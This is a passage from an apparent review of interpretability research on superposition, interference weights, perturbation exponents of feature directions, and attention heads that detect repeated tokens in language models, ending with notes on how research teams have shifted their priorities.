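| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
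| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences of random pairs | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive and sparse-autoencoder directions differ clearly from the controls. The evidence for MELBO is weaker because its interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps those of the controls. The curves fit well. For wealth and gender, the measured points lay on average 1.2% from a curve with exponent 2.40.

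When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated contrastive directions toward random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when they repeated the contrastive measurement in the other five models and with different layers, texts, thresholds and measures of the response.

To check the method on known features, they applied it to a version of Vaintrob's sparse denoiser with 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. Its connections were random, and they fitted only two scale factors. True feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave exponents of 2.3 to 2.6, similar to those for the contrastive directions in language models. The language models' true features may therefore have higher exponents than the candidate directions. But the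 measurements would also fit a weaker effect along accurate directions.

### What else could raise the exponent?

Training may have made the models robust to small changes in their activations, which could produce plateaus without any error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge this, but point out that the difference between candidates and controls would still need an explanation.

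Normal activations may instead lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and later layers may move vectors that lie off the surface back toward it. This would correct errors without relying on feature directions that are the same everywhere.

An exponent above 2 also doesn't show that a model has more features than dimensions. The 33 contrastive directions are far fewer than the thousands of dimensions in Gemma's residual stream. A network with perpendicular features and a separate threshold for each would also respond less to mixtures. The result is consistent with error correction in superposition, but the exponent measures only how selective the model is.

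A high exponent does not show that a direction is a feature either. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Connections that exist only because space is short

Interference affects how researchers read a model's weights as well as its activations. Suppose one component writes to the residual stream along direction a, and a later component reads along direction b. The dot product a·b measures how strongly the first directly drives the second. Researchers call it a virtual weight because the model does not store it as a separate number. If there are more components than dimensions, many of these products must be nonzero, even for unrelated components.

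*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such connections interference weights and demonstrates them by reinterpreting the toy autoencoder ReLU(WᵀWx + b) as a circuit. Ideally, this circuit would connect each feature only to its own output. But the actual connections are the entries of WᵀW, so features that share dimensions also affect each other's outputs.

Their first example has n = 100, m = 20 and p = 0.02. If the directions have length one, the lower bound on overlaps means the squared off-diagonal entries sum to at least 400. There are 9,900 of these entries, so their root mean square is at least 0.2, compared with 1 for the intended connections.

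Olah and colleagues propose two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between an observed weight and an ideal weight that the narrow layer does not distort. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. The two definitions can classify the same weight differently.

Training the same network twice from different random starts also helps to separate intended connections from interference weights. In one example, the intended connections were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

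Size alone is not always enough to identify interference weights. In a harder example, the network had to compute ReLU(Ax + v) for 128 features through 16 dimensions, where A was a sparse matrix of intended connections. The useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. Olah and colleagues describe the work as very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims.

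### An interference weight in a real text model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), a follow-up from the AI company Anthropic, found such weights in a model trained on English text and code. The model has one attention layer, one MLP layer and 2.9 million parameters. Its 4,096 possible tokens share a residual stream of 256 dimensions.

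The team replaced the MLP neurons with 4,096 learned features, plus a correction for what these features missed. They then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave about 331 million weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model has to predict the final "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse.

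The team measured two properties of each weight. Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that acts directly on one output, it is

½·w²·E[s²·q(1−q)]

where s is the activation of the weight's source and q is the probability of the output token. This formula shows how a large weight can have little effect. If other parts of the model keep q near 0.0001, the factor q(1−q) is about 1,600 times smaller than at q = 0.2.

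The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does.

Large weights are not always misleading. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters, and those weights were helpful. But for a feature that responded to the ends of French words, the largest weights were to Arabic-script tokens and were ineffective or harmful.

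### How much do interference weights affect behavior?

Most virtual weights matter very little. Removing the least effective 70% raised the model's test loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the great majority of the most effective ones were helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

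In a separate sample of 7,765 weights, the total harm from the harmful weights was about 8% of the total benefit from the helpful ones, measured by removing each weight on its own and adding up the effects. This is only a rough estimate, because removing many weights together can have a different effect.

Interference is a bigger problem for anyone trying to interpret the model. About 48% of the sampled weights were helpful on average, which would mean nearly 160 million across the whole model. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would require an estimated 2.4% of all virtual weights, or about eight million, which is still nearly three times the original number of parameters.

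Transformer Circuits Thread attributes this remaining density mainly to the choice of components. A different set, such as tokens grouped by language or part of speech, might need fewer connections. The measurements show that interference weights exist in a trained language model and that the most harmful ones have limited effect, but removing them does not leave a circuit small enough to read. The team also expects the measurements to require too much computation for most connections in the largest models.

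### Attention heads that detect repeated tokens

Attention layers contain several heads. Each head compares the current token with every earlier one and assigns the earlier tokens shares of attention, which add up to 1 and determine how much information the head draws from each. *The Anxiety of Influence* proposes that some heads work like Bloom filters, testing whether the current token has already appeared.

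The search used 100 sentences with a repeated word, such as "doctor", and versions where the second occurrence was a synonym or the word did not recur. In GPT-2 small, four of the 144 heads gave repeated words 51 to 146 times as much attention as the baseline, and no other head exceeded three times. Similar heads appeared in two larger GPT-2 models and in Pythia-160M, almost all in early layers.

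A Bloom filter should give more false positives as it fills up. An early test found this pattern in one head, L3H0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero), but the texts with more distinct tokens were also longer. The revised test fixed the length at 200 tokens and varied only the number of distinct tokens. It counted a false positive when a token that had not appeared before gave more than 0.1 of its attention to the stored tokens.

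| Different tokens | L1H11 | L0H1 | L0H5 | L3H0 and control heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 20 | 97.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 180 | 100% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% |

L3H0 turned out to attend to earlier tokens whether or not they matched. Only L1H11 follows the Bloom filter formula, with a reported R² of 1.0. But the fit has two adjustable parameters, and only two of the five measurements are below 100%, so a close match is not surprising. The fitted filter has about five positions and assigns each token 0.86 of a position, whereas an actual Bloom filter must assign each token at least one.

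L0H1 and L0H5 detect repeated tokens far more accurately than the theory of classical Bloom filters allows. A classical filter with 64 positions, the size of each head's vectors, would give more than 94% false positives for 180 tokens. One likely reason for the difference is that attention keeps a separate vector for every earlier token and can compare the current token with each, while a Bloom filter merges all its items into one fixed array. So the evidence that these heads detect repeats is stronger than the evidence that they work like Bloom filters.

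The attention heads' errors also differ from those in Gibson's network, where a false positive occurs because other codewords happen to cover a token's codeword. The heads' false positives depend on how similar a new token is to an earlier one. When the two tokens' embeddings had a cosine of 0.9, L0H5 gave false positives 37% of the time and L1H11 85%. At a cosine of 0.4, the rates were 0% and 1%. *The Anxiety of Influence* interprets this behavior as that of a distance-sensitive Bloom filter, which tests whether an item is close to anything in the set.

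Replacing the outputs of the four heads with their averages raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.3% on sentences with repeated words and 13.0% on sentences without them, so the heads must do more than detect repeats. The study did not analyze the heads' weights, so it has no equivalent of the codewords Gibson used to explain individual errors.

### Signs of toy structure in loss and activations

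Shi and colleagues describe a test based on how the loss depends on width. The squared overlap between random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so in a toy model with strong superposition, doubling the width should roughly halve the loss from interference. Liu and colleagues fitted the losses of open-weight language models and found that the width-dependent part fell as about 1/m^0.91, or by 47% for each doubling of width.

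The agreement is suggestive, but the analysis treats tokens as the features and examines the geometry of only the final map to the vocabulary. It does not show that interference inside the other layers causes the loss to fall in this way.

In a September 2026 talk, Vaintrob compared language models more directly with the theory of sparse denoisers. According to the abstract, a sparse combination of directions explains language-model activations relatively well, and these activations contain analogs of the structures that toy models learn. The abstract gives no measurements, so it does not show how close the match is or whether the structures perform the same function.

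### Are real features like toy features?

The most basic objection to applying toy results to language models is that researchers do not know the real features. A poor choice of directions can hide a mechanism or create a misleading one, and sparse autoencoders' failures on artificial data show how easily this can happen. One reply is to use parts of the model that are already known. For example, the link from "IN" to "utions" connects two tokens, so finding it did not depend on extracting features from activations.

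Real features are also correlated, whereas most toy models make them independent. Olah and colleagues tested an extreme case with two groups of 100 features, where only one group could be active at a time. Weights between the groups varied more than weights within them and included very large negative values. Features that never occur together can overlap heavily without causing errors, so a theory that treats all overlaps alike would not predict this pattern. The result supports the objection to simple toy models, but also shows that more realistic ones can include correlations and predict their effects.

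Differences in importance and frequency are less of a problem in principle, because Elhage and colleagues and Guo and colleagues included them in their models. These differences can still change the numerical predictions. Shi and colleagues report that the loss no longer follows the 1/m rule if feature frequencies fall steeply enough with rank. The token frequencies that Liu and colleagues measured fall roughly in inverse proportion to rank, which is not steep enough for this to happen.

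Some features may not be directions. Shi and colleagues distinguish the claim that some concepts correspond to directions from the stronger claim that all do, which has reported counterexamples. Toy-model results about particular linear features depend only on the weaker claim, but a complete account of a model would also have to cover any nonlinear features.

### Is superposition the wrong explanation?

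In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, questions whether superposition explains the neurons that originally motivated the theory. Cammarata helped find the image-model circuit that first illustrated superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, but now argues that this reading was mistaken because no later neuron reads the combination. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of that image model were easy to interpret.

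In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. These percentages depend on how much weak activity an auditor counts and on what qualifies as one job. Many responses that seem unrelated may develop through what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself".

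If these estimates are right, polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than researchers had thought. But interpretable neurons do not rule out superposition in the residual stream. In Anthropic's small model, 1,024 neurons write to 256 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap even if each neuron has a clear role.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, considers the Goodfire results in light of the field's original aims, which included anticipating problems that nobody has yet observed. A label that explains a neuron on familiar text may not predict what it does in unfamiliar situations. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on models with unpublished architectures.

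### From one layer to many

Most of the solved toy networks have a single hidden layer. In a language model, later layers can correct an earlier layer's errors, amplify them or use them in ways a single-layer analysis would miss. The perturbation study partly addresses this, because it perturbed activations at layer 2 and measured the effect nearly 40 layers later. But it treats those layers as one unit and does not identify which of them restore the activations, or how.

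Even if a language model clearly used the same mechanism as a small network, that would not explain why training produces it. In the talk *Interpretability: From Art Towards Science*, Batson (2026) of Anthropic compares trained networks to biological systems shaped by their environment and by accidents of their history. Batson says the field lacks a strong theory of how data, architecture and training together produce the structures researchers find.

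Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain models completely in terms of their parts. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritizes work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the team had more urgent uses for interpretability, such as investigating unwanted behavior and monitoring reasoning that models do not put into words. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.
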